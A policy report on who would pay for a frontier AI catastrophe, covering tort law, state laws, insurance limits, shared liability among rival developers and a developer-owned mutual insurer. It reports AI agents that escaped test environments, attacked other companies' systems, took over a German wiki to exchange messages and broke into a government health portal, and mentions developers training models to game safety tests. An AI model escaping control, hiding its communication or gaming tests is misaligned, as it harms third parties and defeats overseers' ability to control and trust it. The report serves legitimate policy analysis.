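Frontier AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear, oil or bank funds. In December 2026, American victims of an AI catastrophe would have to sue the developer, prove that its model caused the harm and usually that the company was careless, and then collect from whatever money it had left. Insurance would probably provide a few hundred million dollars at most. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could probably pay for damage on the scale of a major hurricane, but a developer that depends on investors' money might not be able to.

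### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Under negligence, the default rule, a developer that fails to take reasonable care can owe damages to anyone it foreseeably put at risk (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). Courts treat a breach of safety laws or industry standards as strong evidence of carelessness. In one of the paper's examples, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. The developer could be liable for poor containment.

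The law is less clear when a criminal misuses a model. Companies usually don't owe damages for misuse they could not have foreseen, and some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse. AI developers would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen misuse, since many have publicly warned about it.

Product liability can be stricter, depending on the state, but it applies only if a court accepts that an AI system is a product. By 2024, the few courts that had considered software had mostly said it was not a product unless it was part of a physical object. But in 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. Product liability is harder to apply when a model causes damage during its developer's own tests, before anyone has bought or used it.

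Courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, and how unusual and valuable the activity is. Frontier AI might qualify, but judges rarely add new activities to this category, and they usually don't apply this rule to manufacturers that have already sold the dangerous object.

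In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, partly because it better accounts for a model's benefits to people other than its developer. Similar reasoning led Congress to protect vaccine makers. But Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something that closely resembled a crime, a jury could hear the case without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

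### Proving that a model caused the harm

Even under strict liability, victims must also show that the developer's conduct caused their loss. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the hacker used AI, let alone which model. Several companies may have modified the model or built it into other software before it reached the hacker.

In a civil case, the victim normally has to prove that the harm would probably not have happened otherwise. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 1.8%, and an attack then happens. The chance that there would have been no attack without the model is

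(1.8 − 1) ÷ 1.8 ≈ 44%

This is below half, so without better evidence the developer would owe nothing, even though it had nearly doubled the risk. The attacker's conversations with the model might settle the question. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may have those records, but no records may exist if the attacker downloaded the model.

### The turn toward stricter liability

In the fall of 2026 the Trump administration embraced liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. On October 9 the administration's new AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and remedy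 any harm (Eastland 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

Legal experts doubted that existing law was strong enough. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. Courts also haven't settled how to divide responsibility between the company that built a model and the business that used it. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

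Members of Congress have proposed several ways to close these gaps:

- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would make it easier for third parties to sue them, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.
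- The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The most detailed text is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a template for state legislatures that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. It would make frontier developers strictly liable when a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure, or does more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. A developer could not defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously.

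If several frontier developers had helped build the model, victims could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company could then seek a share from the others. If one company improved another's model and then went bankrupt, the original developer might have to pay both companies' shares. This would be a limited kind of pooled payment, because rivals that had no part in the model would owe nothing.

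The bill would also make it harder to avoid liability by putting a risky project in a subsidiary with no assets, as some tanker owners do with their ships. It would cover a parent company that exercises day-to-day control over how the subsidiary develops or releases models. But passive investors and ordinary cloud providers would be exempt, so victims still could not claim most of the money behind a start-up.

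Strict liability alone would not solve the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer owes more in damages than it can pay. The model bill does not require developers to carry insurance or pay into a fund that could cover the shortfall.

*Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) lists other objections: strict liability might not work, might discourage companies from releasing open models, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The Future of Life Institute's bill could discourage open releases because it would make a developer that let people download its model liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even though the developer could not withdraw the copies or monitor their use. The bill also exempts businesses that use a model, so a developer that had to pay for its customers' mistakes might prefer to provide their services itself.

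### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July incident in which AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company's systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

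California's case against OpenAI will not directly test who would pay for a catastrophe. The state is suing under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, and mainly wants court orders to make OpenAI change its practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, but they could be far higher if it counted every customer OpenAI misled.

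A lawsuit Florida filed in June is closer to an ordinary claim for compensation. The state accuses OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT while hiding its risks and seeks damages under negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026).

The California case also illustrates a drawback of liability. The complaint cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI cyberattacks as evidence that the company knew of the risk. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, which is especially harmful because society relies on developers to find them. California says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 incidents. A fund that based contributions on what developers reported could also discourage disclosure.

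### What state laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California's decisions on implementing the law could influence AI policy well beyond the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour incident-reporting deadline. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day will require annual independent audits from 2028.

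None of these laws is known to require developers to buy insurance, post a bond or contribute to a compensation fund. By contrast, a company that owns just three underground fuel tanks has to show that it could pay for a leak.

The laws could still help victims in court. If a developer failed to follow a required safety practice, a court could treat that as evidence of negligence. Audits and incident reports could also help insurers tell which developers are careful.

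### What insurers exclude

Many ordinary business insurance policies don't mention AI and so may cover some of the harm it causes. Insurers are starting to exclude that harm. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available for general liability policies in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. W.R. Berkley, an insurer, proposed to exclude any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.

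Insurers have two main reasons to be cautious. They usually cannot check how a customer uses AI, so they cannot tell careful customers from careless ones. They also fear that one faulty model could harm thousands of their customers at once.

Some specialist insurers cover AI, but they typically cap coverage at $25 million to $50 million per customer. The largest reported policy for a frontier developer is OpenAI's, which the Financial Times said in October 2025 provided up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That is 1.5% of $20 billion, which Trout gave as the upper limit on what commercial insurers will cover for any one company.

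OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered creating captive insurers, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can set money aside and buy further cover from other insurers. But unless outsiders take on some of the risk, the captive only moves the developer's money from one account to another.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for some copyright claims. A company that paid $1 million and lost $100 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $1 million. These terms do not bind bystanders, who could still sue OpenAI for their full losses. But if they sued the customer instead, the customer would have little chance of recovering the damages from OpenAI.

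### What the developers could pay

Alphabet made a profit of $132 billion on revenue of about $400 billion in 2025 and ended the year with net assets of about $415 billion. The table compares that profit and OpenAI's reported insurance with three past disasters.

| Loss | Approximate size | Time for Alphabet to earn it at its 2025 profit | Share OpenAI's reported insurance would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
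| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | $10bn | 4 weeks | 3% |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005, in today's prices | $200bn | 18 months | 0.15% |
| Covid-19 pandemic, United States only | $16tn | 121 years | 0.002% |

Alphabet could probably survive a loss as large as Hurricane Katrina's if it could spread the payments over several years, as BP did after Deepwater Horizon. Much of its income comes from advertising, which would continue even if regulators shut down its most advanced models. It could also sell shares, since its market value was about $4 trillion in January 2026. Meta would find it harder, because a $200 billion loss would use up nearly all its net assets. Microsoft and Amazon also have large businesses that do not depend on selling frontier models.

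OpenAI and Anthropic have much less money to draw on. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. Its sales have since grown several times over, but it still spends more than it earns. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, mostly because of the profits they expected it to make. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case, and has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. It filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, which could raise more money. But a catastrophe could close either company's main business and frighten off investors just when the company needed to pay victims.

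For companies like these, the owners' potential loss can be much larger than the money available to victims. Suppose a developer worth $800 billion causes $400 billion of harm, and the accident destroys 90% of the company's value. Only $80 billion is left for victims, a fifth of what they are owed, but the owners lose all $800 billion. The owners could therefore have a strong reason to prevent the accident even though the company could not fully compensate the victims.

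That incentive depends on someone tracing the accident to the company, and on customers, investors or regulators abandoning it afterward. It is also weaker at a company that fears losing to its rivals more than causing an accident.

In the $400 billion accident, victims, their own insurers and taxpayers would bear the remaining $320 billion. Proposals to bill rival developers, or to have developers set up an insurer together, would move some of that cost back to the industry.

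## Making AI rivals pay what the responsible developer cannot

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier AI developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Victims would get more money, and because only a few companies would share the bill, each would have a large financial stake in the others' safety. But the suggested formula would divide the bill mostly by developer size, and rivals would struggle to see or influence one another's work. Developers and countries outside the pool could also benefit without paying.

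### From a court judgment to a bill

The plan starts with an ordinary lawsuit. A court finds a developer liable under whatever rules apply, and the developer pays until its money runs out or the damages pass a threshold set below that point. Any insurance it has would delay when its rivals start to pay.

The rivals then divide the remaining damages according to how risky each of them is. Friedman suggests estimating this from a company's computing power, the number of parameters in its models (the values that training adjusts) and its revenue from AI. In simplified form:

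rival's bill = (damages − amount the responsible developer pays) × (rival's risk score ÷ all rivals' risk scores)

If a developer with $100 billion causes $400 billion of harm, its rivals owe the remaining $300 billion. A rival with a quarter of the rivals' combined risk score owes $75 billion of that.

The plan's billing is modeled on the state guaranty associations and its risk scores on the FDIC's. If the plan also copied the associations' yearly payment limits, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue and a limit of 2% of revenue would pay $1 billion a year and take 75 years to pay its $75 billion share. Without a limit, the bill could bankrupt the developer, and the remaining rivals would have to cover its share as well.

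A catastrophe could also make it harder for the surviving developers to raise money. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn that a serious AI failure could set off a stock market crash, because the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. They treat shared liability as one possible part of a larger system, along with insurance, bonds that lose their value in a disaster, and government support.

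Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* discusses charging AI companies for the harm they contribute to, on the model of a Vermont law that bills companies for climate damage. Companies are likely to fight Vermont's charges in court for years, partly by arguing that the state is punishing them for conduct that was legal at the time. Passing Friedman's plan into law before a catastrophe would avoid that objection, because developers would know in advance that they might owe money for a rival's accident.

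### What rivals would gain from one another's safety

Friedman thinks developers neglect safety partly because each fears falling behind. He quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who said he had held back on AI and robots until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not." Shared liability would give a developer little reward for slowing down alone, because that developer would still owe money if a faster rival caused a catastrophe. But it would give each developer a financial reason to make the others more careful.

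That reason could be strong. The developer in the earlier example turned down a $2 billion safety measure that would have saved it only $1 billion. Under Friedman's plan, the measure would also save the developer's rivals $3 billion. If there were four rivals with equal shares, each would save $750 million, so any two could cover the developer's $1 billion shortfall and still save $500 million between them.

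No rival would pay the full $1 billion alone, and each would prefer that the others paid. But five companies can agree more easily than the owners of 95 reactors, who each had far less to gain from a safety upgrade at someone else's plant.

Friedman also expects developers to share tools that detect or restrain dangerous behavior by AI models. Such tools are hard to profit from because competitors can copy them. With shared liability, a developer could benefit from giving one away. If a tool cut the chance of a $400 billion accident at each of four rivals by a tenth of a percentage point, and the developer would have owed $75 billion for any of those accidents, sharing the tool would reduce the developer's expected liability by $300 million. This is the most convincing part of the argument because a developer can publish a tool without inspecting its rivals, although it may not know whether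 they use it properly.

### Whether rivals could see and stop a danger

Monitoring would be harder. A rival can test a released model by using it, but several recent incidents involved unreleased models. Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes powerful unreleased models that escaped from test environments inside AI companies and attempted cyberattacks. A competitor would probably have learned of the danger only afterward.

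*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) found that many AI labs reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for others to verify their claims. Supporters of strict liability cite the same secrecy as a reason to adopt it. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) argues that victims cannot be expected to prove carelessness when the evidence is held by a few labs. If courts have trouble getting that evidence even with the power to demand documents, a competitor will have more trouble getting it.

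Friedman proposes that developers negotiate safety agreements, which could include third-party audits. Auditors could examine a developer's work without revealing its trade secrets to a competitor's engineers. Friedman also proposes an antitrust exemption to protect developers who make these agreements.

Even then, a rival that learned of a danger could not order the developer to fix it. The problem is worst when a developer sincerely believes that its dangerous model is safe. Trout points out that as more developers make such decisions independently, the chance that one of them will make a disastrous mistake rises. Sharing the costs would not correct a founder's overconfidence unless the other developers could withhold something the founder needed.

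Shared liability could also discourage rivals from helping victims after an accident. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other nuclear owners pressed the two to settle, and the case ended abruptly. Those owners were protecting the industry's reputation, but AI developers would also be protecting themselves from a bill of billions of dollars. Their engineers would be among the few people able to explain how a rival's model had caused the harm, and would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

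Trout doubts that shared liability would be enough to make AI developers police themselves, since it did not lead reactor owners to do so before Three Mile Island. The comparison is weak evidence, because the AI developer in the example could owe 15,000 times what an owner could then have owed per reactor. Still, in both cases payment is due only after an accident, and managers who have never seen a catastrophe may not take even a huge future bill seriously.

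### Whether the formula measures danger

Friedman wants safer developers to owe less, but none of the three suggested measures includes safety work. A developer that spent another $1 billion on safeguards would owe the same share. If it earned more revenue by raising its prices, it would owe a larger share even with models that were no more dangerous.

Computing power is a particularly rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute Based AI Policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a newer counterpart that had extra training in reasoning and more time to work through each question. These changes required little additional computing power but raised the score on a test of difficult science questions from 48% to 77%.

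A model's size can also be a misleading measure of its danger. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that developers are rapidly fitting advanced capabilities into models small enough to run on cheap hardware. One method is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes researchers who used as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model to give another model strong capabilities. If developers owed less for models with fewer parameters, they could lower their payments by making dangerous capabilities easier to spread.

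Unlike computing power, revenue gives some indication of how widely people use a model. That matters because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, a model's risk depends partly on how its developer distributes it and how people adopt it. But revenue misses models that people can download for free, since a developer might earn little from a powerful free model however many people used it.

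Size is more useful for deciding which companies should belong to the pool. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favors applying AI rules to companies that spend above a set amount on research or computing power. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats training compute as a way to identify models that need closer examination, rather than as a precise measure of danger. Large companies are also more likely to be able to pay. If bigger models are more dangerous, charging companies by size would also discourage some risk, as a tax would.

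To reward care, the formula would have to include evidence such as safety test results and records of past incidents. The California report describes measures like these as promising but difficult to use. Developers might respond by training their models to do well on the tests and reporting fewer incidents. Even with an accurate formula, the reward for care would be uncertain, because a lower risk score saves a developer money only if a rival causes a catastrophe.

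### Keeping the responsible developer alive

Friedman's main protection against moral hazard is to make the responsible developer pay everything it can before its rivals pay anything. That developer would then have as much reason to be careful as it would under liability alone.

But Friedman thinks it might sometimes be better to save the developer. It might be close to a major safety breakthrough, or its collapse might send its staff and technology to a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor. The law could therefore make rivals start paying at a fixed amount, at a percentage of what the developer can afford, or at a point chosen by an official.

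These alternatives would reduce care. The table applies the safety curve from earlier in the report to the developer with $100 billion. It assumes the developer can keep whatever it does not have to pay.

| When rivals start to pay | Developer's expected loss in an accident | Safety spending | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer has paid all $100bn | $100bn | $3.2bn | 2% |
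| After it has paid $50bn | $50bn | $1.8bn | 4% |
| An official decides, with an even chance of either rule | $75bn | $2.6bn | 2.7% |
| After it has paid $50bn, but it must repay another $50bn over ten years without interest | $81bn | $2.8bn | 2.5% |

Friedman hopes that charging riskier companies more would offset the weaker safety incentive. But a developer's risk score affects only what it owes for other companies' accidents, so the higher charge would not replace the $50 billion that the developer no longer expects to lose in its own accidents.

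Friedman's other remedies include denying the responsible developer government grants and making it repay its rivals over time. Such a loan would help, but how much depends on its terms. In the table, the developer repays $5 billion a year for ten years. If it could otherwise earn 10% a year on its money, those payments would cost it the equivalent of only $31 billion today. Trout counts favorable government loans after a disaster as a subsidy, and low-interest loans from rivals would have a similar effect. At a market interest rate, the developer would bear the full $100 billion loss, provided it repaid the loan.

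A larger loan would not necessarily make the developer more careful. If the developer owed more than its future profits were worth, its owners would do better to let it go bankrupt. A developer with huge debts might also gamble on a risky new model to save itself, as savings and loan associations did when they had little of their own money left to lose.

A court could transfer an AI lab to new owners, which would keep its researchers and technology together without protecting the original owners. The FDIC often does something similar when a bank fails, selling its business to another bank while the shareholders lose their investment. The government could block an unsuitable buyer. This would address most of Friedman's concerns, and the original owners would still stand to lose everything. Deciding in advance to save any developer close to a breakthrough would be riskier, because every developer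 could claim to be close to one.

The developer could take years to pay out all of its assets, and victims should not have to wait. Its rivals could pay victims first and later recover what the developer owes them, as the American oil spill fund does.

Friedman also points out that under shared liability, rivals rather than victims would bear the costs that a judgment-proof developer cannot pay, which would give rivals more reason to object when a developer became reckless. This would clearly be better for victims, but it would help prevent harm only if rivals could find out about the recklessness and do something about it.

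### If courts rarely hold developers liable

Friedman acknowledges that the plan needs effective liability law. If courts seldom find the first developer liable, its rivals have little to fear. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made a similar point about insurance, saying that without liability it would probably not make companies bear the cost of their risks.

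The $2 billion safety measure would prevent $4 billion of expected harm, so the industry as a whole would gain by paying for it if courts always held the developer liable. If courts did so only 30% of the time, the measure would save the industry just $1.2 billion, and it would not be worth buying even if the developers cooperated perfectly. The chance of liability would have to be at least 50% for the measure to pay for itself.

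Even under strict liability, the odds could easily fall below that level because it is hard to prove which model caused a disaster. No liability rule would help with the most extreme disasters because, as Noema points out, nobody could sue over human extinction.

### Developers outside the pool

The law would also have to define "frontier developer". According to the Center for Data Innovation, California's safety law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and applies its strictest rules to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. If a liability pool used the same revenue threshold, a company with $499 million in revenue would owe nothing after a rival's catastrophe.

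A company below the size limit could still cause a catastrophe. The California report warns that rules based on a developer's size can miss influential companies such as DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer that built powerful models. New York's law originally covered distilled models too, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's language.

Lawmakers would then have to choose between letting outsiders free-ride on the pool's members, by paying for disasters that outsiders caused, and giving victims less because the developer had not joined, which victims could not control. The international oil fund chose to protect victims, so oil importers paid for the spill from the *Gulfstream*, whose owner nobody has found. A pool could reduce this problem by including every developer whose model showed dangerous capabilities in testing and charging small companies only what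 they could afford. But a small company that owed very little would have little reason to monitor the others.

### A global compensation fund

AI accidents can cause harm outside the country whose developers fund the pool. The Institute for Law & AI reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki to exchange messages and broke into a private Australian government health portal. An American pool could compensate foreign victims of American developers, but it would have no obvious way to bill a foreign company.

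*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines whether an international system could fill this gap. Tran suggests it would probably combine strict liability with shared funds and agreements between countries, but deliberately does not design a specific institution. The nuclear and vaccine programs Tran discusses offer several possible answers to who would pay and when.

One possible model is the European nuclear system, in which the operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the country responsible for the reactor adds €500 million, and the member countries together add €300 million. For AI, insurers would pay first, then a national fund, then an international one.

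Deciding which company should buy the insurance is harder. Nuclear law makes the reactor's operator responsible for almost everything. But in one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot from an American company's free model, and the chatbot gives inaccurate health advice. The local company is easier to sue but might be a start-up with little money. The American developer can probably pay more but may not have known about the chatbot. Charging developers for catastrophes and local companies for smaller accidents would be a reasonable compromise, since few start-ups could pay for a catastrophe.

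Using public money would be controversial. Tran argues that governments have a weaker case for supporting AI companies than vaccine makers, because AI companies mainly pursue profit and their products do not clearly benefit everyone. If taxpayers covered the largest losses, companies would keep the profits and have less reason to be careful. Governments might also compete for developers by weakening their rules. According to Tran, few scholars want a government to cover the whole cost unless that government helps create the risk or benefits directly from it.

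Countries would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. A fund could borrow the thresholds in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It could also pay victims without requiring proof of fault, as an international program did for people injured by Covid-19 vaccines, including those in countries with weak courts. But victims of an AI accident would find it harder than vaccine claimants to show what harmed them.

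Some harms appear slowly. The European nuclear rules generally allow ten years for property claims and thirty for personal injuries, because radiation can cause illness long after an accident. Tran would also consider environmental damage, biased algorithms and the erosion of cultures. These would be very hard to measure or trace to one company. A fund for sudden disasters would be more practical, because one that also covered these harms could spend its money on disputed claims before a catastrophe happened.

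The countries with the largest AI industries may have the least reason to join the fund. The United States and China are competing for an advantage in AI, and Tran expects that rivalry to make each suspicious of the other and more willing to let foreigners bear the losses from its accidents. A country that stayed out would spare its developers the contributions and still benefit if the fund made other countries' models safer or compensated victims of that country's companies.

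Nuclear treaties had the same weakness. Europe's main system and the United Nations one were not linked until the late 1980s, so victims in a member of one might get nothing after an accident in a member of the other. China stayed outside both. Governments also argued over whether countries with few or no reactors should help pay for accidents at larger and riskier plants elsewhere. Countries that mostly import AI could similarly object to contributing, and a requirement to buy expensive insurance could exclude the poorest of them.

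The oil fund offers a way around some of these problems, because it charges the companies that receive oil rather than the countries that own the ships. An AI fund could similarly charge developers according to their sales in member countries. An American or Chinese company would then have to contribute if it wanted those customers, even if its own government refused to join. The fund would still miss companies that gave their models away or sold them only in nonmember countries. It could raise money for victims, but because it would charge by sales rather than by safety, it would give developers no additional reason to make a model safer.

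## An insurer owned by the AI developers

AI developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe by insuring one another. Trout proposes a law that would require the few frontier developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against named catastrophes and stop them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell that much, so the developers would have a strong reason to set up a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly.

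Two billion dollars is too little to compensate the victims of a catastrophe or to make premiums a major cost for a developer. The proposal is promising mainly because developers could not legally operate without insurance, so the mutual could insist on inspections and safeguards.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. Its co-founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, have written with Trout in favor of a mutual. A law requiring AI insurance would probably bring the company business. Trout did the original research before joining the company and without its funding.

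### What the law would require

Trout first argues that it would not work to require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of insurance for all kinds of harm. Several insurers would compete for customers and claims data, perhaps by setting prices too low. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and they would have little reason to examine each customer closely. Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through captives, their own insurance subsidiaries.

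Trout's preferred law would apply to only a few developers and cover only catastrophes, such as biological attacks or the collapse of critical infrastructure. The insurer could not exclude these and would need a high financial strength rating, such as an A from AM Best. The law would bar captive insurers because they are not independent of the developer and have no stake in its rivals' safety.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover for 6% to 10% of the insured amount each year, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. At 10%, cover of $2 billion would cost $200 million a year, or about 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The leading developers could afford that, but Trout expects most insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. A mutual should be cheaper because it can return money to its members in years without claims.

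The fallback is a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurance companies each take part of a risk that none wants alone. Trout expects it to charge more than a mutual and do less to reduce losses, which gives developers another reason to cooperate. But it might be hard to set up. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of this kind, sells $500 million of cover per site, which, after inflation, is not much more than insurers offered in 1957. The AI pool would have to provide four times as much per developer, against a risk insurers understand less well.

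### How the mutual would work

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist take their model from a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The insurer encouraged people to build with brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. A brick house also protects the houses around it, and a mutual that insured every frontier developer would likewise benefit from a safeguard no matter which developer used it.

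Much of the detail on pricing comes from the July 2026 paper by Trout and colleagues, which deals mainly with businesses that use AI agents. The paper expects many of the same methods to work for developers' catastrophic risks. An insurer would estimate losses from tests of the AI system and data on how heavily people use it. In simplified form:

premium = expected loss × adjustment for design, safeguards and sector + charge for failures that hit many customers at once

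The last term matters because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business uses, so a flaw in one model could cause thousands of claims on the same day.

An annual questionnaire would soon be out of date, because the paper estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. The insurer would keep testing models, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. It could borrow engineers from its members to help, as nuclear plant owners do through INPO. It could also refuse to insure a developer that did not meet a minimum safety standard.

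After an accident, the members would review what went wrong. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, July 2026) points out that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations. It recommends that insurers encourage or require a technical report before they settle a major claim, then use the findings to update their standards. Its best precedent is a project that studied malpractice claims against anesthesiologists. The project identified new safety measures, which helped to reduce deaths sharply and also lowered premiums. An AI mutual would have far fewer claims to learn from, so it would also need reports of near misses.

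The members would also pay for safety research together. Insurers have done this before, founding Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment and later paying for car crash tests. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that crash-test ratings stay reliable because insurers lose money if the ratings are wrong, whereas an inspector hired by a developer does not. A mutual would also lose money if its inspections were wrong, but the developers it inspected would own it.

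### What $2 billion of cover would change

The table shows who would pay if a developer with $100 billion in assets had $2 billion of cover.

| Damage | Mutual pays | Developer pays | Victims left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $1bn | nothing | nothing |
| $10bn | $2bn | $8bn | nothing |
| $400bn | $2bn | $100bn | $298bn |

In the largest accident, insurance raises the share of losses that victims recover from 25% to 25.5%. The insurance does not make the developer less careful about such an accident, because the developer loses everything either way. If the premium accurately reflects risk, the developer becomes slightly more careful, and the chance of an accident falls from 2% to 1.96% on the safety curve from the earlier examples.

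Moral hazard is more likely with the $1 billion accident, because it would cost the developer nothing beyond its premiums. The mutual could correct this by making the developer pay part of the loss itself, for example the first $200 million of any claim.

The mutual itself would have only a modest financial reason to demand expensive safeguards. The $2 billion safety measure from the earlier examples cuts the chance of the $400 billion accident by one percentage point, which would save the mutual $20 million in claims. Under Friedman's plan, the same measure would save rivals $3 billion, 150 times as much.

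Inspections are cheaper than safeguards, but they might still cost the mutual more than they save in claims. If each of five members had a 2% chance per year of using up its cover, the mutual would expect to pay $200 million in claims a year. An inspectorate with INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million would have to prevent about half of those claims to pay for itself.

Trout has two answers. Insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million, partly because one large claim could bankrupt them. And once the possible loss is large enough, raising it further probably doesn't make anyone much more careful. The first point is plausible for a new mutual with few members. The second may also be true, but $2 billion seems low for companies that spend far more than that on computing each year.

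A better argument for a small policy is that some precautions work against accidents of every size. A mutual worried about a $2 billion cyberattack would want developers to keep experimental agents from escaping, which would also make a much worse accident less likely. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because the first serious failure could be catastrophic.

To pay two full claims, the mutual would also need $4 billion, or $800 million from each of five members. Members should pay much of this in advance, since a catastrophe could leave them short of money.

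Other arrangements would have to cover larger losses. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Trout and colleagues think private insurance could just about absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger catastrophes, they would rely mainly on the government, which could charge developers for its promise to pay and require better security in return. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous models.

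Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their principal if a specified disaster happens, could add some private money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues the bonds could also compel AI labs to adopt tougher safety standards. But such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, and investors in AI bonds would still need someone to assess each developer's risk.

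Combining the mutual with Friedman's plan would give its members much more reason to be strict. A developer that could owe $75 billion for a rival's accident would want far more thorough inspections than one whose only shared cost was a $2 billion policy. In a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Friedman suggests that developers liable for one another's catastrophes might form a mutual without being told to. Many of the largest American law firms own mutuals together even though they compete for clients.

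### Two other insurance schemes

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to buy private liability insurance. An industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would back insurance for rare, extreme losses.

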